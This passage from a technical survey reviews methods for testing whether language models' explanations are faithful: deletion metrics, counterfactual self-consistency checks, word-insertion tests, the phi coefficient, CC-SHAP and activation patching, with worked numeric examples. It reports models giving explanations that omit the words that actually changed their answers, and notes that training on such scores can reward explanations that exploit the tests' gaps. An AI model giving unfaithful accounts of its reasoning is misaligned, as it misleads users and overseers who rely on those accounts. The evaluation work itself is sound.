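With the correction, random scores no longer look good on sufficiency, as intended. The results for comprehensiveness are much less clear. On Llama, attention and Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time, did slightly worse than random. On Mistral, the best method beat random by 0.021. Huang and Chan found that methods had an advantage over random only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether this was because the tasks need that much context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

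Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from one dataset of yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. Without that dataset, its average is 0.55, behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. A score above 1 means the altered prompt moved the model's predictions further than blanking everything did. Even the random baseline scored 1.888 on those questions, so $H_0$ was probably small there, and dividing by a small number exaggerates differences between methods. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by comparing scores on the same metrics to choose how many of the model's layers it uses for each model and dataset.

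The metric also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention weights after the change. When Huang and Chan kept the weights from the original prompt, Value Zeroing had the best comprehensiveness on Llama, and Grad-ELLM fell below most of the other methods. Recomputing the weights is closer to what would happen if a user sent the altered prompt. But both versions set embeddings to zero, which Huang and Chan acknowledge is unlike natural text.

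The same size problem affects the sentence-level gap. Suppose a target sentence depends on a single fact and a random selection includes a share $q$ of the facts. The selection contains the fact the sentence depends on with probability $q$, so sufficiency averages $q$, comprehensiveness averages $1 - q$, and the average gap is $2q - 1$. Selecting 20% of the facts at random gives an average gap of −0.6, and selecting 80% gives +0.6. Rezaee and colleagues used one kind of sparse random selection as the baseline for every method. The baseline's negative gap may therefore partly reflect how few facts it selected. A fairer baseline would select the same number of facts as each explanation.

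### When the model already knows the answer

Memorised knowledge especially limits comprehensiveness. Rezaee and colleagues told the models to write biographies using only the facts in the prompt, but a model that has read about the person can still supply a missing birthplace. They tested random selection and seven explanation methods that need only text. When they removed the facts selected by any one of the seven, Llama's entailment score was still between 0.42 and 0.54. The ideal score is zero, but no explanation can reach it if the model restores the removed facts from memory. The formula's treatment of neutral pairs probably also accounts for some of the remaining score. Sufficiency has the reverse problem, because memory can raise it even when the explanation selected the wrong facts.

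Trinh and colleagues point out that a passage can have a low removal score because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned the same information in training. For example, a passage may correctly state that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model also learned this in training, removing the passage changes nothing, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would throw away the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

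They measure accuracy with the full context, with none, with only the top-ranked passages, and without those passages:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

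Dividing by the gain from the full context accounts for what the model could answer without help. To make the model rely more on the context, Trinh and colleagues also compute both ratios before fine-tuning it on some of the documents. With one passage selected on Llama 3 8B, the TracLLM method had a utility of 0.50 and a removal impact of 0.75, while ContextCite scored 0.38 on both. With three passages, ContextCite had a slightly higher geometric mean of the two measures, 0.56 compared with 0.53 for TracLLM.

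For three of the four methods tested, every ratio on this model is a multiple of one eighth. This pattern would appear if the full context raised accuracy by eight percentage points and the figures were rounded to whole points. In that case, a single point of accuracy would change a ratio by 0.125, and most of the differences between methods would be only one to three points.

Trinh and colleagues then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement on this model was 0.36 to 0.43. Two random rankings of six passages, the number in the dataset they built, would score roughly 0.3. They consider this instability a fault because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same information.

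That is a fair criticism if the scores are meant to show which passages support an answer. If they are meant to explain the model's behavior, the ranking should change, because the fine-tuned model no longer needs some of the passages. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by also running the question with no context. If the model gives the same answer, a low score is not evidence that the passage is irrelevant.

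### Scoring the example against random orders

In the example, the model gives "At about 15:10" a log-probability of −6.5 with no context and −0.5 with all three sentences, so the context adds 6.0. Dividing by this range gives the share of the support that survives a deletion:

$$R(S) = \frac{L(S) - L(\emptyset)}{L(\text{all}) - L(\emptyset)}$$

where $L(S)$ is the log-probability with only the sentences in $S$. When sentences 2 and 3 remain, for instance, $R = (-5.5 + 6.5)/6.0 = 0.17$. The last column below is the average share lost over the first two removals, and higher is better.

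| Order of removal | Share left after one removal | Share left after two | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

An explanation that ranks the drive above the flight loses 0.70 of the support, only 0.11 more than a random order, which loses 0.59. The explanation that puts the flight first beats random by 0.32. But a random order would match it one time in six, so the evaluator needs many prompts and should report the average margin over random. Longer prompts have too many orders to try them all, but a sample is enough.

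An explanation's sufficiency score should be compared with the average score of random selections of the same number of sentences. An explanation that names sentences 1 and 2 keeps 0.98 of the support, and one that names only sentence 1 keeps 0.57. Random pairs keep 0.58 on average and random single sentences keep 0.24, so the two explanations score 0.41 and 0.32 above their baselines. Most of the difference between their original scores came from the extra sentence.

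Dividing by the range also makes models easier to compare. Suppose a second model gives the answer a score of −2.0 with the full context, −3.5 with none and −3.2 without sentence 1. Removing sentence 1 lowers the score by 1.2, far less than the first model's 5.0, but the falls are similar as shares of the range, at 0.80 for the second model and 0.83 for the first. The range should still be reported next to the share, because with a range of only 0.1, a fall of 0.08 would also give a share of 0.80, and a trivial change in the prompt could easily cause a fall that small. The evaluator should therefore set a minimum range before running the test and report how many prompts fall below it.

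## Checking whether a model acts on the words and edits it names

When a chat model explains its own answer, it often names words in the input that supposedly decided the answer, or an edit that supposedly would have reversed it. Either claim implies how the model will respond to a changed input, so an evaluator can test it with text access alone. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this a self-consistency check. It needs neither the word scores nor the stated confidence that gave Huang and colleagues coarse results with ChatGPT.

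### One decision, three sessions

Suppose a chat model reads the résumé of a biology graduate and has to say whether the candidate suits a senior software job. The check has three steps:

1. Ask for a decision, allowing only a few fixed answers. The model says no.
2. In a second session, give the model the same résumé and ask for a minimal edit that would produce a yes. The model changes the biology degree to one in computer science.
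3. In a third session, submit the edited résumé with exactly the same question as in step 1. If the model now says yes, the explanation passes.

The last session has to be new because the user asked for a yes in the old conversation, and the model may simply give one. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured this effect in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* On an income-prediction task, Llama-3.3-70B's edits produced the intended answer 67% of the time in a new session and 99% when the earlier conversation was still there. When a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had to revise arithmetic problems so that the answer became a given number, it reached that number in 0% of new sessions and 86% of continued ones.

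The old conversation can also lower the rate, which fell from 92% to 54% for one reasoning model on film reviews. An evaluator therefore can't run the check in one conversation and subtract a standard correction.

The result also depends on which answers the prompt permits, particularly when the explanation is a list of words. Suppose the model's explanation lists "superb" and "moving" as the words that decided a review's sentiment, and the evaluator hides both. If the only permitted answers are "positive" and "negative", the model has to guess, and it may guess the same label as before even though its explanation was right. If the prompt sets no limits, the model may decline to answer, as happened in earlier deletion tests, leaving gaps in their results.

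Madsen and colleagues added "unknown" to the permitted answers and told the model that the text might contain redacted words. They asked the model to list the words without which it could not determine the sentiment, so if the list is correct, the model should answer "unknown" once those words are redacted. That answer then counts as a result instead of missing data. They used the same question before and after redaction, so any effect of the new wording applies to both answers.

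They tested three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What the model writes | What the evaluator submits | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | An edited text meant to get the opposite answer | The edited text | The opposite answer |
| Important words | A list of the words needed for the answer | The original text with those words redacted | "Unknown" |
| Redaction | The text with the important words already redacted | The redacted text | "Unknown" |

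A list can pass even if some of the words on it didn't matter. In one example, Llama 2 had to decide whether a news item supported the statement that Hotmail had raised its storage capacity to 250MB. The model listed "Hotmail" and "250MB", but also Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which the item mentioned only as rivals. When all the listed words were hidden, the model answered "unknown", so the whole list passed.

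### Results on the models of 2023

Madsen and colleagues ran the check on chat versions of Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The four tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, answering multiple-choice questions about very simple synthetic stories (bAbI-1) and about longer stories (MCTest), and deciding whether one text entails another (RTE). The researchers kept only the cases the model had first classified correctly and dropped replies in which it declined the task.

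Llama 2 70B wrote counterfactuals that passed on film reviews but not on the other tasks. Its lists of important words did well on entailment and the simple stories, but poorly on film reviews. Mistral's word lists, by contrast, did far better on film reviews than any other model's, despite its small size. Falcon 40B did best on film reviews with redactions and never did well with counterfactuals. Larger models generally passed more often, but Falcon 40B did worse than Falcon 7B at redacting the simple stories, where only a person and a place matter.

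The paper shows these results in charts, without exact rates. It concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, so users should not trust self-explanations in general. These models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The dependence on the task is still worth remembering, because someone who had tested Llama 2's counterfactuals only on film reviews would have greatly overrated them.

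### Ten newer models

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applied the counterfactual check to ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. All ten date from 2024, so the results are not direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Given film reviews and sentence pairs from the ERASER benchmark, the models had to answer "positive" or "negative", or "yes" or "no", with no "unknown" option.

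The flip rate is the percentage of edits that changed the model's answer. Closeness is one minus the edit distance between the two texts, as a share of the longer one. Overlap is the share of the model's changes that fall on words that ERASER's annotators marked. These are the results for the basic prompt:

| Model | Flip rate, reviews (%) | Flip rate, sentence pairs (%) | Closeness, reviews | Overlap, reviews |
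|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 55.4 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 84.4 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 94.7 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

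Across all models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. In a regression, each doubling of size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in flip rate, but the gains levelled off at larger sizes. The regression implies a gain of 37 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters (about three doublings), but Llama gained 2.5 points on reviews and 22.4 on sentence pairs.

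The largest models' counterfactuals for entailment now pass about nine times in ten, whereas in the 2024 results Llama 2 70B could not write them reliably. The comparison is inexact because the datasets differ and the newer test doesn't offer "unknown" as an option. Model size also has a more regular effect than it did among the 2023 models.

Kalyvas and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are better at explaining themselves is less certain. Llama 1B changed about half the text of the average review, yet its answer changed only 3% of the time. It may give nearly every review the same label, as Llama 2 did in the masking experiment described earlier, in which case even a perfect edit would not change its answer. The study does not report how accurately each model classified the original texts, so some of the correlation between model size and explanation quality may come from small models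 being poor classifiers.

Larger models also tended to have higher overlap (rank correlation 0.78). Even so, nearly half of the largest Qwen model's changes to reviews fell outside the words annotators had marked. The study does not report how much overlap random edits would produce, which would depend on how much of each text was marked.

The researchers tried two other prompts. In one, the model wrote the edit in the same conversation as its first decision, though the final question was separate. This prompt gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons and is closer to what a user does. The basic prompt tells the model which label the text received, but not that the model itself chose it.

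In the other, the model first listed the words behind its decision and then changed only those. This gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 comparisons and the highest overlap in 15 of 20. Kalyvas and colleagues say that it lowered faithfulness. Their figures support this for the three largest Qwen models, but the average flip rate over all ten models was slightly higher than with the basic prompt, at 59% against 58% on reviews and 67% against 66% on sentence pairs. Edits can therefore look much more like a human explanation with almost no change in how often they flip the model's decision.

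### How small the edit has to be

An edit that reverses an answer may still explain very little. Madsen and colleagues describe a reviewer who called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly awful and complained about its American look and Kelly's Irish accent. They asked Llama 2 70B to make the review positive with as few edits as possible. The model wrote a new review that praised the film throughout and excused the accent. It then classified the new review as positive, so the explanation passed the check, but the explanation didn't show which complaint had mattered.

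A useful counterfactual is therefore also minimal, meaning that no smaller change would have reversed the answer. A high closeness score doesn't show that an edit is minimal. A closeness of 0.78 still means that about a fifth of the review changed, and an edit that changes almost nothing is very close to the original but may not reverse the answer. Checking that an edit is minimal requires knowing the smallest edit that works, and there are too many possible texts to try them all.

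Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs with only two to four features. In one task, a model predicted from age and education whether a person earned over $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, the researchers could ask the model about all 1,920 possible people and find the nearest person who would get the other answer. They did the same for house prices and heart disease.

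Their distance takes the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range and averages over the features. The excess distance of an edit is

$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

where $z$ is the original input, $z'$ the model's edit, and $z_M$ the nearest input with the opposite answer. Suppose a model predicts a low income for someone aged 30 and would switch at 34 (these ages are invented). Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79. If the model says "had this person been 50", the distance is (20/79)/2 = 0.127, against a minimum of (4/79)/2 = 0.025, so the excess is 0.10. If it says "had this person been 32", the edit is small but false, because the answer would not have changed.

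The seven models in the study, which included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, made both kinds of error. When asked only for a counterfactual, they nearly always reversed their answers but changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the average share of edits that reversed the answer on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any task.

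Mayne and colleagues ruled out some benign explanations for the failures. Llama 3.3's predictions were stable under 50 rewordings of the income question, except close to the boundary, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every rewording. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly. The model did not seem to try to predict its own answer. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found none in which the model considered whether the edit would change its own decision. It reasoned instead about some external classifier. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

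They found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success, which seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.87. The two studies probably measure different skills. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, but a review has room for many changes, and replacing most of the criticism with praise produces a review well past the boundary. Larger models may be better at such rewrites even if they can't locate the boundary.

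For ordinary text, an evaluator can check a weaker form of minimality by undoing the model's changes one at a time. If the answer stays reversed without a change, that change was unnecessary. An edit with six changes takes six more calls to the model. A different, smaller edit might still exist, but this check would have shown that the Ned Kelly rewrite included unnecessary changes.

### What a pass or a failure can mean

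Anyone who reads English can guess that changing "awful" to "fantastic" will make a review positive. A model that predicts how people react to texts, and judges texts much as people do, will therefore pass the test without any special knowledge of itself. Madsen and colleagues accept this but argue that the explanation is still faithful because it correctly describes the model's behavior. Their argument is reasonable for a counterfactual, which claims only that a changed input would get a different answer, but less convincing for a claim about how the model reached its decision. Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether an explanation is true to the model's inner workings.

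There is some evidence that the models were relying on general knowledge about people. When Madsen and colleagues changed the prompts to ask what "you" or "a human" would answer, Llama 2 70B's results changed little. The overlap with human annotations doesn't rule this out, since a model that only predicted human reactions would also edit the words people had marked.

An evaluator can test for self-knowledge by having a different model write the edits. If the second model's edits reverse the first model's decisions just as often, the first model's explanations may be correct, but they are not evidence that it has special knowledge of itself. Cases in which the first model decides differently from most people are more informative than ordinary film reviews, because a model relying on general knowledge of people would make the wrong edit.

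A model can pass the redaction check even more easily by hiding the whole text, since it will then answer "unknown", which the check counts as faithful. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this but report that they did not see it in practice. More subtly, a model could still answer "unknown" whenever it sees many redactions, whichever words they cover. As in the deletion test, subtracting the result for redacting an equal number of random words corrects for this.

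A failed check is harder to interpret than a pass, because a different prompt might have produced an edit that worked. Madsen and colleagues therefore call failures less informative, and they varied their prompts to see whether their results held. The results held for Llama 2 70B. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 wordings of each request with Llama 3.3 on house prices, and none produced edits that were both valid and minimal. When failures persist across this many wordings, the prompt is probably not the cause. Whether another prompt would have worked matters little to users who ask once, in ordinary words, because they see only the explanation that wording produces.

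In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues (2025) propose sampling several counterfactuals with more randomness and keeping one that passes. If each attempt succeeded independently 36% of the time, seven attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. A counterfactual that passes gives the user a true statement about the model's behavior. However, the higher success rate comes from repeated sampling, so the share of first attempts that pass is still the figure to report for the model's ability to explain itself.

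When the evaluator bases the target label on an answer key, a model whose first answer was wrong can pass without editing anything. For example, if the model calls a positive review negative and is then asked to edit the review to make it negative, it can return the text unchanged. Madsen and colleagues avoided this by discarding wrong answers, but those are often the answers that most need explaining. Kalyvas and colleagues instead asked for the opposite of whatever the model had said, which fixes the problem and keeps the wrong answers in the sample.

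An example in their appendix shows why this is worth doing. The model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. It then changes "animal" to "cat", and its answer becomes no. The edit shows the user that the model accepted an unspecified animal as a dog, but not a cat.

### Two hundred decisions

Suppose a chat model decides whether 200 refund requests meet a shop's policy. The evaluator knows the right answers and asks the model for the smallest edit to each request that would lead to the opposite of the right answer. The counts in this example are invented.

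| First decision | Requests | Model declined to write an edit | Edit got the target answer | Edit did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 158 | 8 | 105 | 45 |
| Wrong | 42 | 2 | 36 | 4 |

The 36 passes in the second row show little, because the model had already given the target answer. The evaluator also undoes, one at a time, the changes in each of the 105 successful edits in the first row. It finds at least one unnecessary change in 63 of them, which leaves 42 edits with no unnecessary changes.

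| What counts | Passes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, with refusals as failures | 141 | 200 | 70.5% |
| Refusals excluded | 141 | 190 | 74.2% |
| Refusals and wrong first decisions excluded | 105 | 150 | 70.0% |
| The same, with no unnecessary changes allowed | 42 | 150 | 28.0% |

The first and third rates are almost equal only because refusals lower the first rate by about the same amount as free passes raise it. With a different model, these errors might not cancel. The evaluator could also repeat the check on the 40 wrong decisions that have an edit, this time asking for the opposite of the model's own decision. If 24 of those pass, the rate is 129 out of 190, or 67.9%, and the sample still includes the wrong decisions.

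Counting "unknown" answers differently can also change the result. If 12 of the 45 failures in the first row were "unknown", a rule that counts any changed answer as a flip would give 117 passes out of 150, or 78%. For a counterfactual, "unknown" should count as a failure, because the model predicted that the edit would produce the opposite decision.

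## Checking free-text explanations for reasons they leave out

A chat model that advises against a loan may explain that the applicant's income is low. Low income may have counted against the applicant, but the explanation leaves out a decisive reason if the model would have approved the same application without a remark about the applicant's accent. The checks in the previous section can't find this omission because they test only the words and edits that the model names. An evaluator can look for omissions by adding a possible reason to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

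### Adding a word to the input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, do this in three steps:

1. Add a word or short phrase to the input.
2. Run the model again and keep the cases in which its answer changes.
3. Check whether the new explanation mentions the added text. If not, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, a model is given a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony and must judge the sentence "A tall person in a suit" against it. It answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the sentence becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", but the explanation is "A man is not a tall person." The explanation gives height as the reason and leaves out the colour, which changed the answer.

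Atanasova and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and also text from a small model they had trained to find insertions that change the answer. With each method, they tried four candidates at each of four positions. They tested versions of T5, a small language model, fine-tuned on human-written explanations. When insertions changed the answer, the explanation omitted the added text in 49% to 58% of cases on sentence pairs and in 74% to 88% on two common-sense tasks. These rates don't estimate how often ordinary explanations omit a reason, because a search that tries more insertions will find more omissions.

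The added word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to other words. An explanation that names those other words would then fail the test despite being right. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not test it. Their software looked only for the exact words added and would have missed paraphrases, so they checked 800 cases by hand and found none. I expect more paraphrases from chat models, which write more freely than a small model trained on short, formulaic explanations.

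### An explanation that always passes

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that an explanation that repeats the whole input always passes, since it contains every added word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with a short proof that a model that picks its answers at random and copies out the input as its explanation gets a perfect score, although the explanation gives no information about which words mattered.

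The test should also include inserted words that made no difference. A useful explanation mentions inserted words more often when they made a difference than when they did not.

The 2024 paper also objects to counting only changed answers. An insertion that moves the probability of a label from 49% to 51% can change the answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not. Its Correlational Counterfactual Test therefore measures the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after it, $P$ and $Q$:

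$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the added word. These are the results for the base model Llama 2 70B when it gave its answer before its explanation:

| Task | Changed answers with no mention of the word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
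| Choosing the sentence that violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations of common-sense questions rank first on the insertion test and last on the correlation. These explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they contained most of the added words whether or not those words mattered. The model was imitating 20 worked examples with explanations written by the dataset's annotators, so the result also reflects how those annotators wrote.

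### The phi coefficient

The correlational test needs label probabilities, which some closed models don't provide. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues replaced the distance with a simple yes or no for whether the answer changed. The correlation between two yes/no variables is the phi coefficient. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of answer-changing insertions that the explanations do and do not mention, and $c$ and $d$ are the same numbers for the other insertions, then

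$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 insertions for each of two models, and 20 of them change each model's answer (the counts are invented):

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, word mentioned | 15 | 10 |
| Answer changed, word not mentioned | 5 | 10 |
| Answer unchanged, word mentioned | 60 | 8 |
| Answer unchanged, word not mentioned | 20 | 72 |
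| Omission rate on the insertion test | 25% | 50% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.42 |

The first model scores better on the insertion test, but its explanations mention three-quarters of the added words in both groups. Readers therefore can't use a mention to judge which words changed the answer, and phi is zero because $15 \times 20 = 5 \times 60$. For the second model, phi is $(720 - 80)/1{,}537 = 0.42$. Of the 18 added words its explanations mention, 10 (56%) changed the answer, compared with 10 of the 82 (12%) they omit.

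Across the datasets, models and prompts in the 2025 study, phi accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlational score, while the insertion test accounted for 9%. An evaluator who can see only the model's text therefore loses little by using phi instead of the original score.

Phi does depend on how often insertions change the answer. Write $h$ for the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, $f$ for the share of other words they mention, and $k$ for the ratio of answer-changing insertions to the rest. Then

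$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(kh + f)\bigl(k(1-h) + 1 - f\bigr)}}$$

For the second model, $h$ is 0.5, $f$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 0.25. In the 2025 study, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answers when the task was to choose the sentence that violates common sense. At that rate, the same $h$ and $f$ would give a phi of 0.15 instead of 0.42, although the explanations are just as informative. Scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

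Phi also favors short explanations when insertions rarely change the answer. Suppose longer explanations mention 80% of the words that matter and 30% of the rest. Their phi is almost the same as the second model's when 20% of insertions change the answer (0.41 compared with 0.42), but lower when only 1.4% do (0.13 compared with 0.15).

To deal with this, Siegel and colleagues ask a chat model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot $h$ against $f$ for each level and take the area under the outer boundary of the points, which they call F-AUROC. A model whose mentions are unrelated to the effects scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. With only the two levels of detail in the last example, the area is 0.785 no matter how often the answers change, although $h$ becomes hard to estimate when few answers change.

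The insertions sometimes revealed influences that few readers would guess. Qwen 2.5 72B was asked whether a description of a man sweeping the ground near a person entering a building implied that the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, and its explanation was only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

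Both correlational tests check only whether the added word appears in the explanation, so an explanation that calls the word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. Like occlusion, they also miss redundant reasons, because adding a second sufficient reason may not change the answer. Training models on phi-based scores, covered in a later section, can reward explanations that exploit these gaps.

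### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank consider agreement between a model's outputs necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answer by one process and a matching explanation by another, and no comparison of outputs would reveal it. They accept that this limits their own measure, CC-SHAP, too, but CC-SHAP does compare how the model uses its input in the two cases:

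1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, and divide it by the total size of all the values, ignoring signs.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

In an invented example, "film", "not" and "bad" have shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the answer. An explanation with shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.98, and one with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.44. CC-SHAP doesn't require adding words to the input or searching the explanation for mentions of them. It takes about four minutes per example, and its results varied little between repeated runs, unlike those of the older tests.

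Shapley estimates run the model on inputs with many words missing, so CC-SHAP shares the problem of unnatural inputs with the deletion test. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use activation patching instead. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, takes three steps:

1. Replace a few words of the input so that a different answer becomes correct. The original answer and explanation should now be less probable.
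2. Patch hidden states from the original run into the altered one, one token position and layer at a time, and measure how much of the original output's probability returns. This gives a grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation, averaged over its tokens.
3. Take the cosine similarity of the two grids.

For an output $y$, token position $i$ and layer $l$, the entry in the grid is

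$$C_{i,l} = p_{\text{patched}(i,l)}(y) - p_{\text{altered}}(y)$$

Replacing words worked better than the older technique of adding random noise to them. Replacement switched the probabilities of the two possible answers, as it should, while noise made them similar, which suggests that the model could no longer do the task.

Yeo and colleagues also compared patching with SHAP on pairs of statements that differ in a few words. Patching gave the differing words more importance than the rest in nearly 95% of cases, and SHAP did so much less often. This comparison favours patching, because patching alters exactly those words, and restoring their hidden states at an early layer almost certainly restores the answer.

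Patching looks further inside the model than CC-SHAP does, but neither score reflects what the explanation means. If a model writes "I ignored the word 'blue'", that sentence depends heavily on "blue". If "blue" also decided the answer, both scores can be high even though the explanation is false. The insertion test has the same weakness because it would count the sentence as mentioning "blue". An evaluator still has to check the claim itself, for example by removing "blue" and seeing whether the answer changes.

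### Does instruction tuning make explanations more faithful?

Yeo and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, using 100 examples per task and averaging the results over three random seeds. The base models got three worked examples in their prompts, and the chat models got none. All the models answered first and explained afterwards.

| Task and model size | Patching score, base | Patching score, chat | CC-SHAP, base | CC-SHAP, chat |
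|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions, 2B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Common-sense questions, 9B | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Common-sense questions, 27B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Sentence pairs, 2B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Sentence pairs, 9B | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Sentence pairs, 27B | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Identifying illogical statements, 2B | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
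| Identifying illogical statements, 9B | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Identifying illogical statements, 27B | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The patching score is higher for the chat model in all nine pairs, averaging 0.36 against 0.21. CC-SHAP is higher for the chat model in only five pairs and lower in all three pairs of 27-billion-parameter models. The chat models also did better on the insertion test in every pair, but Yeo and colleagues count an unchanged answer as faithful on that test. A model whose answers rarely change when words are inserted will therefore score well regardless of its explanations.

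Parcalabescu and Frank had found a similar but less regular pattern when they gave neither kind of model worked examples. On sentence pairs, CC-SHAP rose with tuning from −0.11 to 0.13 for Llama 2 7B and from −0.08 to 0.18 for Mistral 7B, but fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for Falcon 40B.

Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study is much larger, with 34 base models, 41 chat models, 20,000 insertions per dataset and ten worked examples in every prompt. The examples for the base models included explanations. The study tested the chat models with and without explanations in the examples, and at the five levels of detail.

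Chat models had higher phi on common-sense questions and base models had higher phi on sentence pairs, so neither kind scored higher overall. The study shows these averages in charts, without exact values. The mention rates help explain the difference. Base models copied the length of the annotators' explanations, which were longer than the chat models' own on common-sense questions and shorter on the other two tasks. Where base models wrote more than chat models, they mentioned more of the added words, both those that mattered and those that did not, and where they wrote less, they mentioned fewer of both. Giving chat models the annotators' explanations as examples shifted the length of their explanations and their mention rates in the same directions.

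Siegel and colleagues conclude that length may account for much of the difference, and that base and chat versions of the same size often fall at different points on the same trade-off curve. Larger models did better than smaller ones at any given trade-off. I find this convincing for phi, since the study varied length directly in the chat models. This conclusion doesn't refute the patching result, because a model could use the same hidden states for its answer and explanation without getting better at mentioning the words that mattered.

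Length could still affect the patching score, which averages over the explanation's tokens. Suppose each token's grid equals the answer's grid plus independent noise three times as large. Averaging over 10 tokens would then give a similarity of about 0.73, and averaging over 40 would give 0.90, even if the model worked the same way in both cases. The difference in scores could also come from the worked examples, which only the base models had, or from accuracy, which was higher for the chat model in eight of the nine pairs. In the ninth, which compared the 27-billion-parameter models on sentence pairs, accuracy was 91% for the base model and 90% for the chat model, and the patching score rose only from 0.34 for the base model to 0.39 for the chat model.

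To separate these accounts, an evaluator could give the base and chat versions of a model the same worked examples, with explanations of a fixed length, and keep only the questions that both answer the same way. The evaluator would compute the patching score for both versions on identical explanation texts, half written by each version. If the chat version still scored higher on both halves, length couldn't be the reason. For mentions, the evaluator would compare the versions at the same value of $f$. A higher $h$ for the chat version would mean that tuning had helped, whereas under the length account $h$ would be the same for both.

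### Hints in the prompt

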